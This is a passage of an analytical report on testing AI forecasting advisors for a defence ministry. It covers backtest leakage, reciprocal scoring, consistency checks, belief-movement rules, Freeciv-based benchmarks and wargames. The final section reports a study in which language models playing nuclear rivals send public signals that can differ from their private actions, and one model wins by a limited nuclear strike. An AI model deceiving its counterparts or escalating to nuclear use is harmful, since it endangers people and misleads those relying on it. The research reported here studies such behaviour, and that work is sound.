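A clean backtest can only cover the time since the model's training cutoff. In December 2026, that gives about seven months for a model with a May 2026 cutoff. A five-year test would need a model trained only on text from before December 2021. Some researchers train models on text up to a fixed date, but these models are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them and found near-chance accuracy on facts from both before and after the cutoffs, so the models are too weak to stand in for a modern advisor.

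*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, January 2026) presents a military planning model and tests it on 127 major strategic decisions made between 1945 and 2020. It reports that the model predicted outcomes with 73.2% accuracy at 12 months and 58.6% at 60 months, against 54.2% for human experts at 60 months. But the model's training text included campaign histories, think-tank reports and journals, some of it as recent as 2026. The paper describes no step that kept the outcomes of the 127 decisions out of that text or limited the model to what people knew when each decision was made, so the 58.6% figure is not evidence that the model can forecast five years ahead.

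The 58.6% figure would be weak evidence even without leakage. With 127 cases, its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 67%, so the model may have done no better than chance. The paper also treats any Brier score below 0.25 as a sign of good calibration, though 0.25 is the score for always saying 50%. An official who sees a claim like this should ask when the training text ended and when the test events happened. If the events came first, the claim needs a very good explanation of why leakage didn't produce the result.

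A ministry has some long-range test questions that public researchers lack. Its archives may record facts that never became public, such as what a rival's cabinet privately decided in 2016, so a commercial model could not have read about them. There would be few such cases, limited to what the ministry's spies happened to learn, and a model might still infer some of the answers from public events.

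### Scoring forecasters against each other

No backtest can score the causal forecast that the ministry's decision depends on, because the ships either sail or stay in port, and the ministry will see only one of those outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method for such questions. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into independent groups, and scores each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster states f and the other group's median is m, the penalty is (f − m)². Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for anticipating other people's answers.

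Rewarding agreement can encourage accuracy because, if you expect the other group to be capable and careful, your best guess at its answer is your own best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match.

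All three answers are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone else says zero, a person who works hard and says 500 million loses the prize. Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does. Then neither zero nor 100 million can win. If the prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number, the only equilibrium left is for all three to do the work and say 500 million. The argument depends on those assumptions, especially the last, since careful people who work hard on a question like the causes of war often still disagree.

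### What the two experiments found

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that would resolve within weeks, so that they could check it against the real outcomes. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online, of whom 1,284 passed the quality checks, and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One expected to be scored against the real outcomes, another expected to be scored on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that accuracy would not count.

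The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations. More negative numbers mean greater accuracy. The second measure uses each person's full range of estimates instead of only the middle one.

| Group | Middle estimate | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
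| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat no scoring. It matched outcome scoring on the middle estimate (p = 0.40) and did slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03). This shows that people try about as hard when promised a reciprocal score as when promised an outcome score. Because the forecasts ran for less than four weeks, the result does not show that the panel's answers are accurate over ten years.

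The second study used the method on questions that can never resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with no change in policy, and under each of 13 policies if the government introduced it immediately. Eleven were single policies and two were bundles. The forecasters could see only their own team's discussion.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order (rank correlation 0.83). They put a bundle of mask-wearing rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, expecting it to save over 40,000 lives in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low places of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, although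 the order they considered was stricter than most that governments imposed.

The forecasts that did resolve show that skilled, independent and well-motivated forecasters can converge on numbers that are far too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. The ranking of policies could still be right, but nobody can check it in the same way.

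### Objections to reciprocal scoring

A forecaster may expect the other group to be biased and adjust their own forecast towards that bias. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong forecasting records have little bias to adjust for. In a survey after the second study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had departed from them only slightly. This reply does not address a bias that everyone shares without noticing, and the forecasts for 2021 suggest there was one. In October 1973, a panel of Israeli analysts would have earned excellent reciprocal scores for wrongly predicting that Egypt's military exercise was not cover for an attack.

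The method also discourages forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read a revealing article in a little-known language should ignore it if the other group has probably not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss such an article. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That argument works for public sources, but in intelligence the crucial fact may come from one agent in a rival's ministry whose reports only six officials can read, and adding fifty analysts without access would not help.

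For lazy or colluding forecasters, they suggest anonymous teams, visible contributions to the discussion, and prizes for well-argued reasons.

A more basic limit is that an advisor gets the best possible score by matching the panel. Suppose the true yearly chance of an attack is 2% and the panel's median is 10%. An advisor that correctly says 2% gets a penalty of 0.0064, while one that repeats the panel's error gets none. A ministry that scores its AI advisor against human experts can therefore learn whether the advisor is about as good as they are, but not whether it is better. This limit matters more as AI forecasters catch up with the best human ones.

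Replacing the human panel with AI systems creates another problem, because copies of one model agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that were hard for another model. On 125 of them, all eight runs fell on the same side of 50%, and on 89 of those that side was wrong. Some of the 89 were probably reasonable forecasts of events that turned out surprisingly, since the questions were chosen for their difficulty. Still, the eight runs were clearly not independent.

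Letting copies of a model see each other's forecasts pulls those forecasts together. Goel and colleagues let three identical agents see the group's combined forecast and told them their score would reward useful departures from it. Their forecasts still converged, while those from separate runs drifted apart, and the two setups were about equally accurate. Models from different developers make a better panel, but they learn from much of the same text. Before treating their agreement as evidence, a ministry should check how often they are wrong together on resolved questions.

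### Checking that the forecasts fit together

A ministry can also test an advisor without waiting for outcomes or using a panel, by checking whether its forecasts are consistent with the rules of probability. The chance of a blockade within ten years cannot be lower than the chance within five. The chances of a blockade and of no blockade must add up to 100%. The chance that the rival both passes an inspection law and imposes a blockade must equal the chance of the law times the chance of a blockade given the law.

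Paleka and a different group of coauthors turned such rules into a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The test measures how much profit a trader could make from a model's contradictions. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and the Republicans 60% too. A trader who sells the model a $1 bet on each party, at 60 cents each, collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever party wins. The more money a trader can make without knowing anything about politics, the less consistent the forecaster. The paper found that more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores once questions resolved.

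That correlation makes the test useful for screening out bad advisors, but a coherent advisor can still be badly wrong. An advisor that gives every rival a 1% chance of attacking this year, and correctly calculates all its other forecasts from that number, passes every check. A developer could also build software that adjusts a model's answers until they are consistent, which would raise its score without adding any knowledge of the world.

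### How much a forecast should move

Probability theory also limits how a forecast can change over time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, shows that the squared changes in a rational forecaster's probability should add up, on average, to the fall in its uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p).

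The proof takes a few lines. Let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. A rational forecaster cannot expect its forecast to rise on average, because it would then have raised it already, and the same goes for a fall. So the average of q, written E[q], is p. The expected squared movement is

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

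The expected squared movement of a forecast and the expected drop in its uncertainty are equal for each day, so their totals over many days are equal too. For example, a forecast of 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16. If the answer comes out tomorrow, there is a 20% chance that the forecast jumps to 100%, a squared movement of 0.64, and an 80% chance that it falls to zero, a squared movement of 0.04. The average squared movement is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

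Now suppose the ministry's advisor puts the chance of a blockade at 20%, then 50%, 20%, 50% and 20% in successive months. Each change of 30 points adds 0.09, so total movement is 0.36. Uncertainty starts and ends at 0.16. This much movement with no fall in uncertainty suggests that the advisor overreacts to each month's headlines.

The path of a single forecast can't prove that the advisor is flawed, because the rule holds only on average. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 40% chance of reaching 50%. Half the events that reach 50% should happen, so a higher chance would mean that more than 20% of the events happen. By the same logic, it has at most a 62.5% chance of getting from 50% back to 20%. The chance of making this round trip twice is therefore at most 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 × 0.625, or about 6%. If the advisor's forecasts on dozens of unrelated questions swing like this, the ministry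 can be confident that something is wrong.

Too little movement is also a fault. If an advisor's forecast climbs from 20% to 100% in eight steps of 10 points, its movement is 0.08, only half the 0.16 fall in its uncertainty. A single steady climb can happen by chance, but an advisor whose forecasts often drift in one direction is probably reacting too slowly to news, as the agents in FutureSim seemed to do.

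The ministry should average many runs of an AI advisor for each date before it applies the test, a precaution that is mostly unnecessary with human forecasters. In the eight-run experiment by Liptay and colleagues, forecasts for the same question typically varied by about 8 percentage points from run to run. If the ministry starts a fresh run each week, that randomness alone adds an expected 2 × 0.08², or about 0.013, to the squared movement each time. Over a year this comes to about 0.67, while a forecaster starting at 20% should expect a total squared movement of only 0.16 by the time the question resolves.

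An advisor can pass the movement test, like the other consistency checks, without giving the ministry any information. If it forecasts 50% every month until the deadline, its forecasts show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so it passes perfectly until then.

### Early indicators of distant events

A ten-year question can also produce some evidence in its first year or two. A rival planning to blockade the island by 2036 would probably take visible steps first, such as passing a law that claims the right to inspect ships in the strait. The ministry can ask its advisor to forecast those steps, called interim endpoints, and can score each forecast when it resolves.

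An indicator is useful only if the distant event is much more likely when the indicator appears than when it doesn't. Let r be the chance that the indicator appears, and d the gap between the chance of a blockade with it and without it. Learning whether the indicator has appeared is then expected to reduce uncertainty about the blockade by

r(1 − r)d²

The invented example below starts from a 28% chance of a blockade within ten years, which has an uncertainty of about 0.20. By the movement rule, the forecast's expected movement is also about 0.20.

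| Indicator within two years | Chance it appears | Blockade if it appears | Blockade if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival passes an inspection law | 30% | 56% | 16% | 17% |
| Rival seizes an outlying islet | 5% | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| Rival holds its yearly naval exercise | 90% | 29% | 19% | 0.4% |

Seizing the islet would raise the danger as much as the law would, but it is so unlikely that the ministry will probably learn little by waiting for it. The exercise is the easiest of the three to forecast, but the ministry would learn almost nothing about a blockade from it. An advisor could score well on a long list of indicators like the exercise.

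The numbers in the table are themselves forecasts, so the ministry has to check them, and it can test some of them against history. The first row implies that a rival passes such a law before about 60% of blockades and in about 18% of cases where no blockade follows. Historians could count how often governments took similar legal steps before past blockades, and how often they took them without a blockade following. There may be only a handful of cases, but even these could rule out a link that the advisor has simply assumed. For the remaining numbers, the ministry could use reciprocal scoring, with independent panels estimating the chance of a blockade with and without each indicator.

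Another test is whether the advisor's updates match its earlier conditional forecasts. If it forecast that an inspection law would raise the chance of a blockade to 56%, but puts the chance at 30% after the law passes, it should be able to cite other news that explains the difference. Otherwise, at least one of the estimates was flawed.

A plausible indicator can improve while the outcome it is meant to predict does not. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients who took the drugs died. Similarly, a ministry could persuade a rival to drop its inspection law and record a success for the advisor that recommended the effort, even though the danger of a blockade had not changed.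 The rival can also learn which signs the ministry watches and use them to hide its plans, as Egypt did in 1973.

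## Does accurate forecasting mean good advice, and can simulated worlds test it?

The tests described so far measure how accurate an advisor's probabilities are. A ministry also has to act on those probabilities, and an error that barely affects a Brier score can change its decision.

### When to mobilise

Suppose mobilising costs 1 unit whether or not an attack comes, and an attack on an unprepared country causes a loss of 20 units. Assume for simplicity that mobilising prevents the whole loss. If the chance of attack is p, the average loss from doing nothing is 20p, so the ministry should mobilise when p is above 1/20, or 5%.

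One advisor says 2% and another says 10%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0064, but they give opposite advice.

| True chance of attack | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of mobilising | Cost of following the wrong advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Much larger errors can be harmless if they don't change the advice. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and one advisor forecasts 30% and the other 60%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.09, fourteen times the earlier difference, but both advise the ministry to mobilise.

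The Brier score misses this because it averages over every possible decision. Let t be the threshold for a decision, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. Measure costs in units of that loss, and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A ministry whose advisor states q will act, at a cost of t, whenever t is below q. Otherwise it pays X. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average cost is

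∫₀^q t dt + ∫_q^1 X dt = q²/2 + (1 − q)X

Doubling this gives (q − X)² + X. The advisor cannot affect the last term, X, so ranking advisors by Brier score is the same as ranking them by average cost across all thresholds. Only 8% of those thresholds lie between 2% and 10%. Wars cost far more than most precautions, so a ministry's most serious decisions will have low thresholds, and an average over all thresholds gives them little weight.

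The ministry could instead score advisors by the costs of its decision. An advisor would get 0 for advising inaction in a quiet year, 1 for advising mobilisation, and 20 for advising inaction before an attack. This measures usefulness directly, but luck has more influence because attacks are rare and costly. If the true chance is 2%, an advisor who says 2% and advises inaction does better than one who advises mobilisation by 1 in a quiet year, and worse by 19 in a year with an attack. The average advantage is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The rule of thumb that gave 96 cases for the Brier score gives about 170 here.

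Studies of AI forecasting rarely measure the quality of decisions based on the forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combines language models' predictions with forecasts from other sources, and states that its gains concern accuracy and not the decisions that follow.

Mobilising may also change the chance of attack. Suppose an attack on a mobilised country still causes a loss of 8, and the chance of attack is 10% if the ministry does nothing, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 2. If mobilising deters the rival and cuts the chance to 4%, its expected loss is 1 + 0.04 × 8, or 1.32, and it is the better choice. If it alarms the rival and raises the chance to 20%, its expected loss is 2.6, and doing nothing is better. An advisor can be right about the 10% and still give bad advice, because the choice also depends on the chance of attack if the ministry mobilises.

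### Conditional and causal forecasts

The two probabilities in that comparison are causal forecasts. Conditional forecasts sound almost the same but can suggest the opposite choice, because governments often act when danger is already high. In the invented figures below, for example, sanctions reduce the chance of war in every kind of year.

| Kind of year | Share of years | How often governments impose sanctions | Chance of war with sanctions | Chance of war without |
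|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 20% | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 80% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Most sanctions come in tense years, so war follows about 24% of the time when governments impose sanctions and about 4% of the time when they don't. An advisor that gives those two numbers has made perfect conditional forecasts. An official who read them as causal forecasts would conclude that sanctions raise the chance of war by 20 percentage points. Sanctions actually reduce it, from 9.6% if governments never imposed them to 6.8% if they imposed them every year.

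Statisticians write the first kind of forecast as P(war | sanctions) and the second as P(war | do(sanctions)). The "do" means someone imposes the sanctions whatever the circumstances.

Alexander describes one way to get from conditional forecasts to causal ones. An AI system can forecast separately for each combination of background facts, such as whether the year is tense, and then compare cases that differ only in the sanctions. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a fact that affects both the sanctions and the war, such as a secret report that alarmed the government. It also fails if it holds fixed something that sanctions change, such as the rival's oil revenue, because the comparison then misses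 part of the sanctions' effect.

Commercial tools already separate the two kinds of question. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one tool for conditions outside their control and to another, for causal forecasts, when they control the condition. A ministry deciding on sanctions needs the causal tool, but an analyst forecasting how a war would affect oil prices can use the first.

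### Can AI systems forecast consequences?

In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did worse on conditional questions. According to Alexander, the models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement instead of a sudden leap, and would not guess whether current systems are better or worse at such questions than an average intelligent person. Their new benchmark was still a few months away in mid-November 2026.

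Better instructions may not fix the problem. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt written by a superforecaster that made models reason through conditional odds. It was the only prompt in the study that significantly worsened forecasts, by about 0.023 in Brier score. This is weak evidence, because the questions were ordinary and the models are now old.

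One newer test scores forecasts of real policies. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) studies the crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. For each of five policy changes, a statistical model fitted to earlier data estimated what would have happened without the change. Forecasters saw only the earlier data and predicted whether activity would rise, fall or stay within 20% of that estimate. Twelve people and several language models answered the same 40 questions.

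The method needs a frequently recorded measurement with a stable history before the policy. Border incidents or shipping traffic might qualify, but a blockade that has never happened does not. If something else changes in the same week as the policy, the method wrongly attributes its effect to the policy. Forty questions about five policies also provide much less information than forty separate cases.

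Institutions are using conditional AI forecasts before these tests are ready. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard based on four leading models. Each model's forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when conditioned on faster AI progress than the model had predicted. The accompanying white paper also gives preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. Officials will be tempted to read these as estimates of each policy's effects.

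### Choosing what to ask

A ministry that asks only whether the rival will attack may never consider whether mobilising would provoke it. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, describes one of Good Judgment's trials of AI systems as question writers. Adler, who leads the company's question team, had four AI systems draft questions about Russia's war in Ukraine:

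- ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the UN, where Russia can veto anything the Security Council proposes.
- Gemini assumed that exact casualty counts and positions were available.
- Claude asked whether sanctions would pass a 50% threshold without defining how to measure them.
- Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting ended.

AI systems can avoid most of these faults if other AI systems check their draft questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had agents research news stories and company reports and write 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected unclear, trivial or duplicate ones, which left 1,499. A human expert checked 100 of these and found three that could not be resolved fairly. The estimated failure rate is about 4%, half the historical rate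 on Metaculus. In a separate review, forecasters accepted about three-quarters of the questions they saw and called 17% trivial or uninteresting.

A clear question may still be useless to a decision-maker. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how informative a question is. The researchers gave eight models 293 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles on each. For each question, the model had to propose a "crux", a smaller question that would resolve within a 30-day window and shift the probability of the larger event. Another AI agent determined when and how the crux had resolved, and the score depended on how far the market price moved from the day before the crux resolved to the day after.

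Entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measures uncertainty in bits. The value of a crux is how much its answer should reduce entropy on average. In the earlier blockade example, an inspection law had a 30% chance of passing. The chance of a blockade was 28%, and it would rise to 56% if the law passed or fall to 16% if it did not. The value of this crux is therefore 0.11 bits, out of an initial entropy of 0.86 bits.

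Only one of the two answers ever comes true, so the benchmark scores the change that happened. If the probability goes from p to p′, the score is

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This gives 0.25 bits if the law passes and 0.06 if it doesn't. Weighted by their 30% and 70% chances, these average 0.11, which is the true value. Averaging over many cruxes therefore gives a fair estimate of their average value, even though the result for a single crux doesn't show that crux's true value.

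More capable models wrote better cruxes (correlation 0.90), and cruxes from the better models helped other forecasters. But even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and the weaker models' scores were not statistically different from the baseline's.

A question can score high on this measure without being useful. The ministry mobilises when the chance of attack is above 5%, so a crux that moves that chance from 2% to 8% changes its decision but scores only 0.08 bits, while one that moves it from 50% to 80% scores 0.28 bits and leaves the decision the same. The method also requires an actively traded market on the larger question, and other news on the same day can move the price.

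### A world that can be replayed

Causal forecasts would be easy to score if the ministry could live through the same year twice, once with the ships at sea and once with them in port. A simulated world can be run twice in this way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars.

Computer players start a game, and the benchmark freezes it at turn 60. A program turns the saved game into a report of about 300 lines, with tables of each civilisation's treasury, cities, territory and army, a list of past events, and six maps. The forecaster sees only this report. In one example, the Komi civilisation has 19 cities, and the forecaster must predict whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240. The game then continues, and its outcome resolves the question immediately. Forecasts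 range from 30 to 210 turns ahead, in steps of 30.

The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 that ask for a quantity. Lee and colleagues also asked about facts already in the report. The nine models they examined most closely answered these questions almost perfectly, so the models' forecasting errors did not come from misreading the tables.

The nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, with the worst score, 0.287, at 150 turns. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so at the longest horizons the average model did worse than a forecaster who knew nothing, which implies serious overconfidence. GPT-5.1, the best of the nine on yes-or-no questions, averaged 0.220 over all horizons. Today's leading models are much newer, so these scores are better evidence of how hard the test is than of how good today's advisors are.

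To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the game run again. The two changes were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each of the nine models forecast more accurately, on average, when it knew about the change. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

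A placebo test complicates this result. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, scored 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 when the prompt added an "if" that changed nothing. It scored 0.360 when the "if" was the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model responds to the change itself, not just the wording. That seems right, but 0.360 is far worse than always answering 50%, so a model can recognise that an action matters and still be badly wrong about what it will do.

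There is also less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because they all come from 11 games. Even if questions about the same game had an average correlation of only 0.1, the 4,655 questions would carry as much information as about 110 independent ones. The release resolves each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck still affects the score. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each position many times with different random numbers. With 1,000 replays, they could measure a 2% danger to within about half a percentage point. One position would then be enough to tell whether an advisor who says 2% or one who says 10% is closer to the truth, which takes 96 or more cases in the real world.

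### Growth that ends suddenly

Disasters are also common in simulated worlds. The treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games, yet the models did not expect so many civilisations to go broke. For questions about quantities, each model's forecast includes a 10th percentile, the level it thinks the outcome has only a 10% chance of falling below. At the two longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended up below that level.

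Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can do worse on such questions. For 28 models, they compared scores on a general capability index with the accuracy of the models' full forecasts. At 30 turns, more capable models were more accurate (rank correlation 0.67). At 210 turns, the relationship reversed (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), mostly because of the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models detected growth and projected it further, so their high estimates were far too high when growth ended. Their low estimates were about the same as other models'.

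The pattern appears only when growth speeds up and then breaks. More capable models did worse on artificial epidemics (−0.62) but better on a series that grew linearly before crashing (0.61). The reversal also appeared in real data on Covid-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues picked those cases because the growth had ended, so they can't show how common the problem is. Their fairer test used American measles records from 1928 to 1962, without choosing particular seasons. More capable models were better two weeks ahead (0.64) and worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). Influenza showed no such reversal.

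Knowing the history did not reliably help models forecast. When asked directly about past hyperinflations, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, while forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still projected that the trend would continue. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions hide this fault. Two advisors might both give a 40% chance that a rival will have more than 100 missile launchers by 2036, though one's high estimate is 200 launchers and the other's is 2,000. If the rival ends up with 90, both get a Brier score of 0.16, but a ministry that had planned for 2,000 would have wasted a great deal of money or started an arms race. In the simulated worlds, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (0.45) even as their full forecasts got worse. The Forecasting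 Research Institute lists the lack of questions about quantities among ForecastBench's limitations, though Metaculus includes some in its contests. A ministry testing an advisor on arms build-ups should ask for the whole range of its forecast and score all of it.

### From Freeciv to real states

Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' yes-or-no scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The rank correlation was 0.43, and the table shows how it varies with the horizon in the game. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the better of two models in the game is also better on the real questions (50% is no better than a coin toss), assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

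| Horizon in the game | Rank correlation | Chance of picking the better real-world model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 turns | 0.63 | 72% |
| 150 turns | 0.17 | 56% |
| 210 turns | 0.48 | 66% |
| All horizons | 0.43 | 65% |

The 30 models range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, and their game scores also correlated with general capability (0.48). Much of the agreement may therefore exist only because newer models are better at most things. A ministry choosing between two leading systems would probably learn less from the game than the table suggests. ForecastBench's real-world questions were also not about strategy, with examples including whether a swimmer will keep a world record and whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual.

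These correlations concern ordinary forecasts. No equivalent check exists for causal forecasts, because the real world cannot be replayed. Alexander argues that real events are harder to forecast than a game, but that there is no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting should be different in the real world. It might be different because 500 gold affects a Freeciv treasury through fixed rules, while sanctions or a mobilisation work partly through how the rival's leaders interpret them. AI forecasters made errors about such interpretations in the Nigerian and Iranian cases.

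Lee and colleagues acknowledge that skill in the game may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries, because the game's rules never change and its opponents follow scripts. A scripted opponent would not stage a yearly exercise to make its enemy complacent, as Egypt did. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also calls the transfer from simulated worlds to real forecasting uncertain.

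The game also lacks a good human baseline. Ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two of the worlds. Their average forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the options. This shows that people can take the test, but not that a skilled strategist would do well on it. Until superforecasters or military planners have tried the test, a high score could reflect knowledge of Freeciv as much as strategic judgment.

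Tests based on disguised real events avoid the scripted opponents. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) took five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, replaced every name and moved all the dates by up to 180 days. Three other AI models tried to identify each event, and the researchers altered the text further if these models came close. Six models then forecast what happened next from 25 points in each story. Restoring the real names and dates raised the probability scores by only one point out of 100, so the models were probably not relying much on memory.

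The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 75 overall, where trivial guesses score 50. Its probability forecasts scored 82 on a dispute over American tariffs but 66 on the Iran conflict, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55 there, little better than always answering 50%. These scores use the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, but Wang and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order under proper scoring rules. A ministry that tested its advisors on a single crisis could easily choose the wrong one.

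The people in these stories made real decisions, so they could bluff, misjudge each other and change their minds. But the researchers can't rerun events with Washington choosing differently, so they can't use disguised history, or any other backtest, to score advice that nobody followed.

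## What can wargames show about an advisor's quality?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players, human or AI, make the decisions of opposing sides. It can show what an advisor recommends when an opponent adapts to the advisor's last move, which neither a backtest nor a game against scripted opponents can do. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. A Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, and the officers had to decide whether it was a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

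Such a game produces a record of each side's moves and the reasons for them. There is no true outcome to score the advice against, because the crisis never happened and nobody can check what Moscow would have done. Rubel (2006) notes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that most experienced gamers accept that wargames are not predictive, although most games concern the future and people want to apply their lessons there. PolicyEd, a teaching site of Stanford's Hoover Institution, says that games are mainly valuable for explaining the behaviour and choices that lead to an outcome. A ministry that tests an AI advisor this way therefore has to decide which parts of the record are evidence of the advisor's quality.

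### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states resemble the superpowers of about 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

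Every turn has three steps. In the reflection step, a model assesses the crisis, the opponent's honesty and its own forecasting skill. It then forecasts the opponent's next move and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chooses a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which need not match. Both sides act at the same time.

The models choose actions from a ladder of 30 options, each with a description and a number hidden from the models. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities is 1000. The side that chooses the option with the higher number gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game.

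Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 |
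| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint while its position slowly got worse. In a game with a 15-turn limit, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. A ministry that had tested the models in only one kind of game would have chosen a different advisor depending on which kind it used.

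Because the sample is small, luck alone would produce a reversal as large as Claude's about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two reversals are not independent evidence, since the six games between Claude and GPT-5.2 count towards both. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, both players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. A ministry would still learn that the better player depended on the crisis.

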